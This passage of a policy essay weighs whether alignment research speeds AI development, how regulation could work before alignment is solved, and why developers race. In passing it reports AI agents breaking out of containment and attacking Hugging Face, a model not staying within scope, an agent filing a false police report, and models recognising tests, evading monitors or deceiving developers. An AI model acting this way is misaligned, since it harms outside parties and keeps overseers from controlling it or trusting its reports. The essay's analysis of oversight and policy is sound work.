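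He grants that a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but he compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics. She probably needs stronger arms, but she will become a worse swimmer if she trains nothing else. He expects companies to pay for most alignment work because it sells, so he advises people who want to reduce the risk to work on what the market doesn't supply, such as governance, a slowdown or new institutions. He suggests asking whether a piece of work strengthens AI companies or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

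Nielsen says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similar more likely, though he says he desperately hopes to be wrong. He admits that he has no complete alternative plan.

Nielsen's case is strong for faults that keep a model from selling. It is weaker for faults that a company's own tests miss, because the market supplies little research on those. His rule would therefore allow a donor to fund such research, although he says the rule mostly directs funding away from alignment.

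Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised another exception. He argued that if one superintelligence is going to dominate the world regardless of what anyone does, the outcome depends entirely on its goals, so alignment is the main goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a secondary goal with ample support, and that work on it had so far brought such a superintelligence closer. He also suspects that this work has made it less likely that a single system will dominate, and he calls the question complicated.

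### Repairing the faults that leaders can see

Alignment research could also shorten the time left by solving the problems that give leaders a reason to wait. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls into a common blind spot. Leaders will probably hold back an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may release one with an illegible problem because they don't know of a reason to wait.

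Suppose the legible problems will take four years to solve and the illegible ones six. Leaders release AGI once the legible problems are solved, which is two years too early. If a grant funds work that solves the legible problems in three years, they release it three years too early. If the grant instead funds explaining the illegible problems to leaders, they wait the full six years, even though the grant itself solved nothing. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems can have negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He adds that once researchers have made leaders see a problem, it may be time for them to move on to another.

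Dai's argument assumes that leaders will wait until problems are fixed. One reader doubted this, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot praised Hitler. The events of 2026 support the assumption better. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed a training run, so better fixes would have led to an earlier release of the model and an earlier start to the run.

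Dai's argument also conflicts with the fear that companies will skip alignment. If a company is willing to release a model without repairing a fault, a repair can't bring the release forward. Better repairs are useful there if anybody can get the company to adopt them. Both objections could hold in the same industry if cautious companies wait for repairs and reckless ones don't, but then neither applies to every company.

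Other readers objected to different steps in Dai's argument. One objection was that some problems become legible only gradually, and solving part of one may help leaders see the rest. Another was that obscure problems may be obscure because they matter little, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers away from urgent work. A further reader's concern was that the ways people make progress on visible problems often make the hidden ones worse, with feedback training as the central example. He wasn't very worried that this progress would use up the time left.

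Much alignment research still looks beneficial on balance. Research that finds a fault gives leaders a reason to wait, as OpenAI's internal tests did, so it can gain time as well as knowledge. The benefit of repairing visible faults is less certain. Repairs prevent real harm and may teach researchers something about stronger systems, but a donor has to weigh this against the months of delay lost when a fault is fixed, and companies will usually pay for the repairs anyway.

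### When safer systems mean more systems

Casper went further than Nielsen or Dai in his interview with Shapira. He said he was fairly sure he would press a button that halted research on scalable oversight (supervising systems that people can't easily check), on automated alignment research and on aligning superintelligence. He also supports a pause in AI development, so he isn't asking anyone to build unaligned systems.

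Casper's main reason is the Jevons paradox. More efficient steam engines burn less coal per mile, but they also make it worthwhile to run many more engines, so total coal consumption can rise. If alignment research halves the risk from each powerful system and companies respond by deploying three times as many, the total risk rises by about half. If they deploy fewer than twice as many, it falls. Casper finds it hard to see how AI could be an exception, but he doesn't estimate how strongly companies respond. The calculation also treats all deployments as alike, but if the first unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, making the first one safe matters more than how many follow.

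Casper also thinks companies can easily use alignment for safety-washing, because they can advertise their research without changing their business models. He makes an exception for work that removes dangerous abilities from a model, which is part of his own research. Such a model is safer because it is less capable in certain areas, so the work gives its developer less reason to build a more powerful one.

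### Casper and Byrnes

Casper had argued more moderately, in a March 2025 post, that AI safety is a never-ending institutional struggle, not a technical problem to be solved once. He thought alignment would be enough only if AI caused no catastrophe through its wider effects on society and the people controlling it were reliably benevolent and responsible. He wanted the field to prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

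Byrnes replied that hardly any alignment researchers he knew of thought their work was sufficient, and that most talked about races and governance all the time. He argued that the work was still necessary because without it, more and more people would learn a profitable way to build systems that don't care whether humans live. If Casper agreed that humanity needed both technical and governance work, Byrnes said, he should support the technical researchers rather than write as if one kind of work came at the other's expense.

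Casper answered that large parts of the field, including the people who study scalable alignment, interpretability and deception, acted as if alignment were enough, whatever they said. He added that safety probably didn't require further progress on alignment, because researchers were more likely than not already good enough at it.

Byrnes objected that it was circular to define the field as the people working on alignment and then conclude that the field works on alignment. Organisations such as MIRI and 80,000 Hours were putting a lot of effort into governance.

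Byrnes and Casper mainly disagreed over whether alignment was already good enough. Casper thought it was. Byrnes called that position coherent but strongly disagreed with it, and said it needed its own post. Casper had combined the claim that alignment is easy with the claim that institutions are failing, but evidence that institutions are failing is not evidence that alignment is easy.

Byrnes compared alignment to the high-security laboratories that biologists should use for dangerous viruses. A laboratory in Wuhan, he said, still studied such viruses with inadequate precautions, but that didn't make inventing better precautions a waste of time. In his view, some people should make the precautions cheaper and easier to use, while others persuade laboratories to adopt them or argue against doing the research at all. Similarly, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both find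 adequate safety practices and get everyone who matters to follow them. Byrnes considers all of these very hard.

Casper replied that he had never said solutions shouldn't exist. He was addressing the frontier companies and their allies, who he thought gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified. He repeated that progress on alignment could shorten the time left and make misuse worse.

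Byrnes's logic is right, and the evidence since then has mostly supported his view that alignment wasn't already good enough. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make GPT-6.1 Astra stay within its scope and still couldn't do so in time for the planned release. Casper could answer, probably correctly, that a better-governed company would have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Byrnes argued that alignment is necessary, which doesn't show that it should come first.

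A technical researcher who joined the discussion agreed with Casper's broad view of the problem, but worked on technical safety because he had a comparative advantage there. He gave almost all his donations to governance.

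## Can regulation work before anyone knows how to align AGI?

A law could force companies to accept the alignment tax, but it can't make them use a method that nobody has. Critics of early regulation therefore expect that a vague duty, such as "reasonable care" that a system is aligned, would let every company claim to comply. To write a more precise duty, they argue, legislators would have to pick whatever method looked best that year, and companies might still be following it long after researchers had found its flaws. If Congress had ordered chatbot developers in 2023 to train their models with human feedback, the order would have changed little, because the big companies were already doing so. It would also have tied them to a technique that may fail once models surpass the people rating them.

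A letter attributed to Anthropic raised a similar objection in 2024 to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from large models. Readers of the forum post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* discussed a passage saying that the industry was still working out its best practices. The letter proposed that the bill focus instead on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Liability can deter a company from causing a disaster it would survive, but it is little use against a disaster that would leave no courts to enforce it.

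Others want legislators to wait and learn. The policy analyst Dean Ball drafted a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that pairs transparency duties with a three-year "learning period" in which states could not add their own precautionary rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to a similar three-year limit in a current federal proposal, and told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

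### Four kinds of rule

How much anyone needs to know about alignment depends on what the rule requires.

| Kind of rule | What the company has to do | What people need to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Publish its safety plans and report what goes wrong | What the company is doing |
| Outside audits and security duties | Let evaluators in and protect its models from theft | How to test for some dangers |
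| Burden of proof | Make a safety case before it trains or releases a model | How to recognise good evidence of safety |
| Mandated technique | Use a particular alignment method | A method that works |

A company can report that its agents broke out of a test even if it doesn't know how to stop others from doing the same. An auditor who doesn't know how to align a model can still check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether a thief could copy its models and whether a model can write malware.

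Audits do need some science, and much of it is missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Without them, auditors may end up checking paperwork. But these methods would measure danger, and researchers could develop them before they know how to remove the danger.

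Putting the burden of proof on companies requires even less of legislators, who only have to say that a company may not proceed until it has shown that its model is safe. The "Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024", a model bill that Mowshowitz describes in *RTFB*, would have set up a permit system and a new federal agency. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to requiring such proof. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), developers would have to disclose information about a system in advance, and a company that refused could not deploy its system. But a company that disclosed something alarming would not automatically have to stop.

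A regulation requires alignment to be solved first only if it mandates a specific alignment technique. The objection that a law can't require an unknown method is correct about such rules, but hardly anyone is proposing them.

### If nobody can make a safety case

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do serious harm, because monitoring and isolation would stop it, or because it would not try to do harm. Only the last argument needs alignment, so developers of weak models could already satisfy a rule that requires them to prove their models are safe. As models become more capable, the argument from weakness fails first, and the argument from monitoring fails next if models learn to evade the monitors. Developers then need evidence of alignment, and if nobody has any, the rule halts development of those models.

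When evaluators can't measure a model's risk precisely, whether it can be released depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose they can say only that the chance of a catastrophe from a new model is between 0.1% and 20%. The company couldn't release the model if it had to show that the chance was below 1%, but the government couldn't stop the release if it had to show that the chance was above 10%.

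Such a rule also gives companies a reason to pay for alignment research, because they can't sell their next model without a safety case. The halt ends when somebody produces the evidence, so legislators don't have to guess how long alignment will take, as they would with a ban for a fixed number of years.

The rule also has disadvantages. If one country adopts it alone, its companies may lose their lead to less careful companies abroad. Within a country, the most responsible developers are the most likely to obey, so the rule may slow them more than others. And a halt that comes too early may use up time that would be more useful to researchers later.

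In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. Such a rule would also cover models that a company never releases. But a developer would have to make the case before the model exists, using evidence from smaller models and the strength of its containment, and OpenAI has already been wrong about containment once. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Mandatory rules matter because a company can abandon its own proposal at any time.

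Some states are trying to impose a burden of proof through the courts. On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted this would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, and researchers don't agree on that. Until they do, the order would effectively ban the development of self-improving models, but only at OpenAI.

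### The Clean Air Act

Legislators have sometimes set a goal before industry had the means to reach it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. It also required a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year, but didn't specify how to achieve any of these reductions. Carmakers correctly protested that they couldn't meet the deadlines.

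| Year of decision | Who decided | New deadline, by model year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Environmental Protection Agency | Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons 1976, nitrogen oxides 1977 |
| 1974 | Congress | Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons 1977, nitrogen oxides 1978 |
| 1975 | Environmental Protection Agency | Carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons 1978 |
| 1977 | Congress | Hydrocarbons 1980, carbon monoxide 1981, a weaker nitrogen oxide limit 1981 |

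The pressure still worked. When the agency granted the first delay, it set interim limits strict enough that carmakers fitted most 1975 models with a catalytic converter. A coating of precious metals inside the converter helps turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the agency also made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol. A later version of the converter also reduced nitrogen oxides.

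Congress was relying on a technology that already existed in an early form. The engineer Eugene Houdry had developed catalytic converters for exhaust in the 1950s. The remaining problems were the lead in gasoline, the cost, and making a converter last 50,000 miles. These were hard engineering problems, but nobody doubted that a solution was physically possible.

The delays are as important a precedent as the converter, because they suggest that a safety-case rule might not become a halt. The act forbade the sale of cars that missed the standard, so enforcing it on schedule would have closed the American car industry in 1975. Instead, the government postponed the deadline four times. A government facing an AI industry on which much of the stock market depends might likewise postpone the rule or accept a weaker safety case.

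### The Montreal Protocol

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed that by 1998 they would halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. Substitutes for some of these chemicals were already in use. Makers of aerosol cans had used hydrocarbons as propellants since the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and many air conditioners ran on HCFC-22, which damages ozone much less.

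Other substitutes were further from ready. Chemists knew that HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine, could replace the CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners, but nobody made it on a commercial scale. Companies still had to test its toxicity and find a lubricant that worked with it. Electronics firms had no full replacement for the CFC they used to clean circuit boards, though a solvent made from citrus peel appeared within months. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when it no longer expected regulation to create a market for them. The treaty created that market, and governments tightened the treaty as substitutes arrived. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.

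When the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, some ways to cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals already existed, others needed development, and the rest were found because a deadline made them worth looking for. Alignment looks most like the last group, except that chemists had many candidate molecules and could tell whether one would harm ozone.

### Measuring exhaust and measuring alignment

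No one can yet measure how aligned a capable model is. With car emissions, by contrast, an inspector can put a car on rollers and measure how many grams of carbon monoxide it emits per mile. That measurement let Congress write the goal as a number, carmakers tell whether they were getting closer, and courts decide whether a car complied.

A regulator could use a substitute, such as a model's score on tests for deception and power seeking. But companies would train for the tests, and as Chen and colleagues found, gains on a single test may not carry over to others. Volkswagen gamed even an emissions test, selling diesel cars whose software recognised the test and cut emissions only while it was running. Researchers exposed this in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where some of the cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Language models can sometimes recognise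 a test too, but investigators have no independent way to measure a model's real intentions.

A good measurement can also miss something. Under the ozone treaty, governments measured chemicals by their harm to ozone. HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, does almost none, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, so in 2016 governments had to agree to phase down that group of chemicals too. They had thirty years to notice and correct the mistake. Six extra years of dirty cars harmed people's health, but Congress could still try again. With AGI, there might not be time to replace a mistaken standard.

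The precedents therefore support setting goals early, but only where somebody can check whether a company has met them. A law that orders companies to align their models by 2030 doesn't meet that condition. Putting the burden of proof on companies is more robust because uncertainty then counts against them. Still, a regulator who can't measure alignment may be fooled by a persuasive safety case, and needs to be willing to reject every safety case if none is good enough.

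### What current laws require

Current AI laws mostly require disclosure, with some outside checks.

| Rule | Main duties | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the largest general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Disclosure, audits and security | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
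| California SB 813, as introduced | Optional certification by private bodies | Audits | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Carry out and publish a safety framework | Mainly disclosure | Passed |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Audits | Voluntary, signed September 2026 |

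The European Union's law is the strongest of these. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of such a model, order the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. An accompanying code of practice comes close to putting the burden of proof on developers, because companies that sign it promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

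SB 53 works in a similar way. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that companies would have to keep the commitments in their own published frameworks or face fines, and that the law would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) lists the other main duties as risk disclosures and whistleblower protection. A company can comply by following a weak framework, and it is allowed to weaken a strong one if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law avoids locking in the wrong standard because it sets hardly any standard itself.

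SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have rewarded developers for taking precautions instead of requiring them to. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified a developer's precautions, and the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm from its model. The bill's effect would have depended largely on how strict these bodies were.

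The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, groups SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as part of an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. This consensus formed partly because stricter rules failed. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but California's governor vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the first version of RAISE, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Colorado also replaced a broader law on AI in decisions about people's lives with one based on notices, which its governor signed in May 2026. The privacy group EPIC says the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

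President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in July that companies won't address the coming risks without interventions that "actually change the incentives" (quoted in Mother Jones, *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action*, 2026).

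The fines in current laws are too small to do that for a company with a lot to gain. In the earlier invented example, a company stood to gain $200 billion by skipping an alignment method and lose $50 billion through the added risk. It would skip the method unless it expected a penalty of more than $150 billion. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and a fine of 3% of turnover would be $3 billion for a company with sales of $100 billion. These fines are large enough to make a company publish a document. A rule that kept the model off the market until the company had used the method would remove the $200 billion gain.

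### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would also require regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

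The dispute is mostly about its power to stop a model. A stop order would have to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Secretary must personally approve a detailed case, take it to the federal district court in Washington, DC, and show that nothing less restrictive would work.
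- The court must decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and must consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public.
- The order expires after 45 days, and the government must prove the whole case again to renew it.

The personal approval, the test of less restrictive measures and the 45-day limit come from Wiblin's account of the text. The rules for the court come from Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. To keep a model switched off for a year, the government would need nine orders in a row. If it had a 90% chance of winning each one, independently, its chance of winning all nine would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a court that had accepted the evidence once would probably accept it again.

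This is nearly the opposite of a safety case, because the government has to prove danger rather than the company proving safety. Wiblin points out that it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft also bars every other department and agency from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, says the draft would leave export controls and national security powers in place.

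The draft would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. Wiblin expects this to override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Laws on child safety, whistleblowers and ordinary liability would survive. Another clause refers to states halting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk "by statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action". Hashim reads the draft as taking this power away from state legislatures and courts. Wiblin notes that the clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep the power under the current wording, though he thinks the drafters probably meant to remove it.

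In June, Anthropic said that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was then proposing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Critics think Anthropic's leaked draft bill breaks that condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would protect people less than existing law does, in comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

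Anthropic has reason to fear a government that can easily stop models. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", and said someone who took safety seriously might still weaken the shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive to use it responsibly. Wiblin accepts the worry but would address it by leaving the power with the states or letting their attorneys general petition the court too.

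Cimino defends the bill's basic design in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He compares the stop order to emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals, says the thresholds come from California law, and concedes that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also points out that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz calls a big improvement. Mowshowitz answers that losing control of an AI could be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since told lawmakers its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite that wording.

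### Leaving room to change the rules

The fear of locking in the wrong standard is most justified when a law is hard to change. Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim notes that states couldn't act either, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Such a law could leave the country relying on a 2026 understanding of what makes a good audit long after researchers had a better one.

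It also leaves evaluators unlicensed, and the developer pays them. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If each evaluator independently had an 80% chance of spotting a dangerous model, a company that tried three and kept the most favourable report would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting the model through. Cimino says Anthropic is still looking for ways to prevent this "evaluator shopping".

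The rival FRONTIER Act takes the other approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, only seven weeks after its discussion draft (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The government could halt the deployment of dangerous models, and Bullock calls its power to write detailed rules very strong. An agency with that power could start by requiring disclosure and audits, then require safety cases once evaluators know how to judge them.

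The bill's main weakness has been its treatment of state law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the discussion draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The bill as introduced is narrower, but would still bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

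A federal floor lets states try better standards while the science develops. It also leaves companies with the differing state requirements that the industry wants Congress to remove. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the December panel that these differences burden smaller businesses most. That is less of a problem for the FRONTIER Act, since few small businesses train models of the size it covers.

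### Signs of an effect

Safety improvements caused by a law are hard to find. Anthropic says SB 53 formalised existing practice, so the law's main effect on companies like Anthropic may be to stop them from quietly abandoning what they already do. RAISE hasn't taken effect yet.

Incident reporting was first seriously tested in July, half a year after SB 53 came into force, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the reporting duty may not have covered this one anyway. Anthropic's federal framework, which follows state law on catastrophic risk, defines a critical incident as any of the following: theft of or tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or a model deceiving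 its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way. Anthropic's later draft adds a duty to report when a model breaks out and gains access to outside systems. Legislators can evidently use what they learn from accidents to improve reporting rules, without knowing anything new about alignment.

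Four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in California on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites newspapers and broadcasters for several other incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Companies' reports to the state are confidential, so the complaint's reliance on the press doesn't show that SB 53 has failed. California is due to begin publishing anonymised summaries of the reports in 2027.

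No law yet makes the sale of a model depend on evidence that it is aligned, so none has had an effect like that of the catalytic converter rule. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to delay models in the autumn. Fear of lawsuits or coming legislation may have contributed, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

A government can stop a frontier model without waiting for alignment research. In the clearest case, the US government used export controls, which have nothing to do with alignment, to force Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. But export controls contain no test of whether a model is safe, so they gave officials no standard for deciding when Anthropic could restore access.

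## Can companies and states agree to slow down, and what would the time be for?

The US government could make Anthropic switch off two models because Anthropic is under US jurisdiction. But an order to one company doesn't slow its competitors, and the US government can't give orders to developers in China. Slowing the whole field requires an agreement between companies or states, and each has a reason to want the others to slow down while it continues.

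### Why developers race

Suppose two developers each value being first to build a safe AGI at 100, coming second at 20 and a tie at 60. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. Each can be careful or race. The table gives developer A's expected result in two cases that differ only in how dangerous racing is. (All the numbers are invented.)

| A | B | Chance of catastrophe, milder case | A's result | Chance of catastrophe, worse case | A's result |
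|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10% | 54 | 10% | 54 |
| Races | Careful | 30% | 70 | 50% | 50 |
| Careful | Races | 30% | 14 | 50% | 10 |
| Races | Races | 50% | 30 | 70% | 18 |

The milder case is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 30 each, although they would get 54 each if both were careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar table in *Against racing to AGI* to reconstruct the view that a country should build AGI before its rivals.

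In the worse case, A should be careful if B is careful and race if B races. A developer that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will be careful does better by being careful too, so the two mainly need reassurance about each other. In the milder case, A gains by cheating a careful rival, so reassurance isn't enough. But if B finds out in time and starts racing as well, A gets only 30. A therefore does better by not cheating once the chance of B finding out in time exceeds 40%.

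Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, even if AGI would let its owner dominate the world. The likely winner would also suffer from the added risks, and by racing it makes its opponents more likely to race. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible.

### Teams, enmity and information

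*Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models a race among any number of teams to build the first AGI. Each team gets a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a catastrophe.

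Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The rival overtakes if s is greater than Δ ÷ e, so the leader sets s no higher than that. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe.

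If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, that level is 2 ÷ (number of teams × e), with a maximum of 1. The two rules give these chances of catastrophe:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 42% |
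| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the risk, especially when taking risks counts for more than skill. They were more surprised that the risk also rises when teams know where they stand. Teams cut safety the most when they learn they are level with a rival, whereas a team that doesn't know its position improves its odds of winning only a little with each cut.

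The finding is about information on capabilities. Developers might trust each other more if they could see one another's precautions, but this model can't account for trust, because each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do.

### Is better safety knowledge spent on speed?

*Racing to the precipice* describes a model in which the risk falls when safety slows teams down less. If researchers halve the speed a team loses for a given level of safety, a leader with the same lead can have twice as much safety, up to the maximum, and still win. The leader uses the recovered speed for safety because the prize is fixed, so a team gains nothing by building a more powerful system than it needs to win.

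In later models, including some by Robert Trager and his colleagues, developers can respond to a safety improvement by increasing performance, which can cancel out the reduction in risk. Suppose a developer's prize is proportional to the power of its system, but it gets nothing if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is the system's power divided by the amount of safety knowledge. With 100 units of knowledge, the developer does best at power 50, where its expected prize is 50 × 0.5 = 25, compared with 24 at power 40 or 60. With 200 units, it does best at power 100, so the chance of catastrophe is still 50%. If an agreement had capped power at 50, doubling the knowledge would have cut the risk to 25%.

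Better safety knowledge could even make catastrophe more likely. In the worse case of the two-developer table, developers who trust each other are careful, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If research then makes racing less dangerous, as in the milder case, both have a reason to race, and the chance rises to 50%. But if they were already racing, the same research lowers the chance from 70% to 50%.

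A donor to alignment research therefore has a stake in coordination, since a limit that developers obey stops them from giving up the safety gained from her grant to build more powerful systems faster. Without a limit, how much of that safety they give up depends on how much more they earn from a more powerful system. Companies that sell access to their models probably earn a lot more, so they are likely to give up part of it.

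### Restraint before anyone has solved alignment

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that people worried about AI had dismissed restraint too quickly. Societies have held back technologies that looked valuable, such as human cloning and geoengineering, and early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments. She pointed out that even selfish developers shouldn't race if winning is likely to kill them. Her examples show that restraint is possible, though none of those technologies was earning tens of billions of dollars a year when it was held back.

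Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a further reason not to wait for alignment. Of the five catastrophic risks they list, only takeover by a misaligned AGI directly depends on alignment failing. The others are misuse of an aligned AGI, a preventive war to keep a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that ends in societal collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AIs that each do what their users intend. A slower pace could reduce all of them by giving people time to adapt. They also argue that a race would make alignment research less likely to succeed.

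The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that alignment researchers need frontier models to experiment on. Before they had capable language models, she said, they mostly theorised without feedback. She argued that a pause would send them back towards theory and might also move development to less careful countries.

She also warned that capability could jump when a pause ends. If the pause covers large training runs but chips and algorithms keep improving, developers can then skip intermediate models. Suppose these improvements triple the effective computing power that developers can afford each year. After a two-year pause, they could train a model with nine times as much as before, without first studying one with three times as much. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit on training runs in stages, but developers would press them to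 raise it faster. Governments could also include chip production in the pause, but that would make the pause much harder to negotiate.

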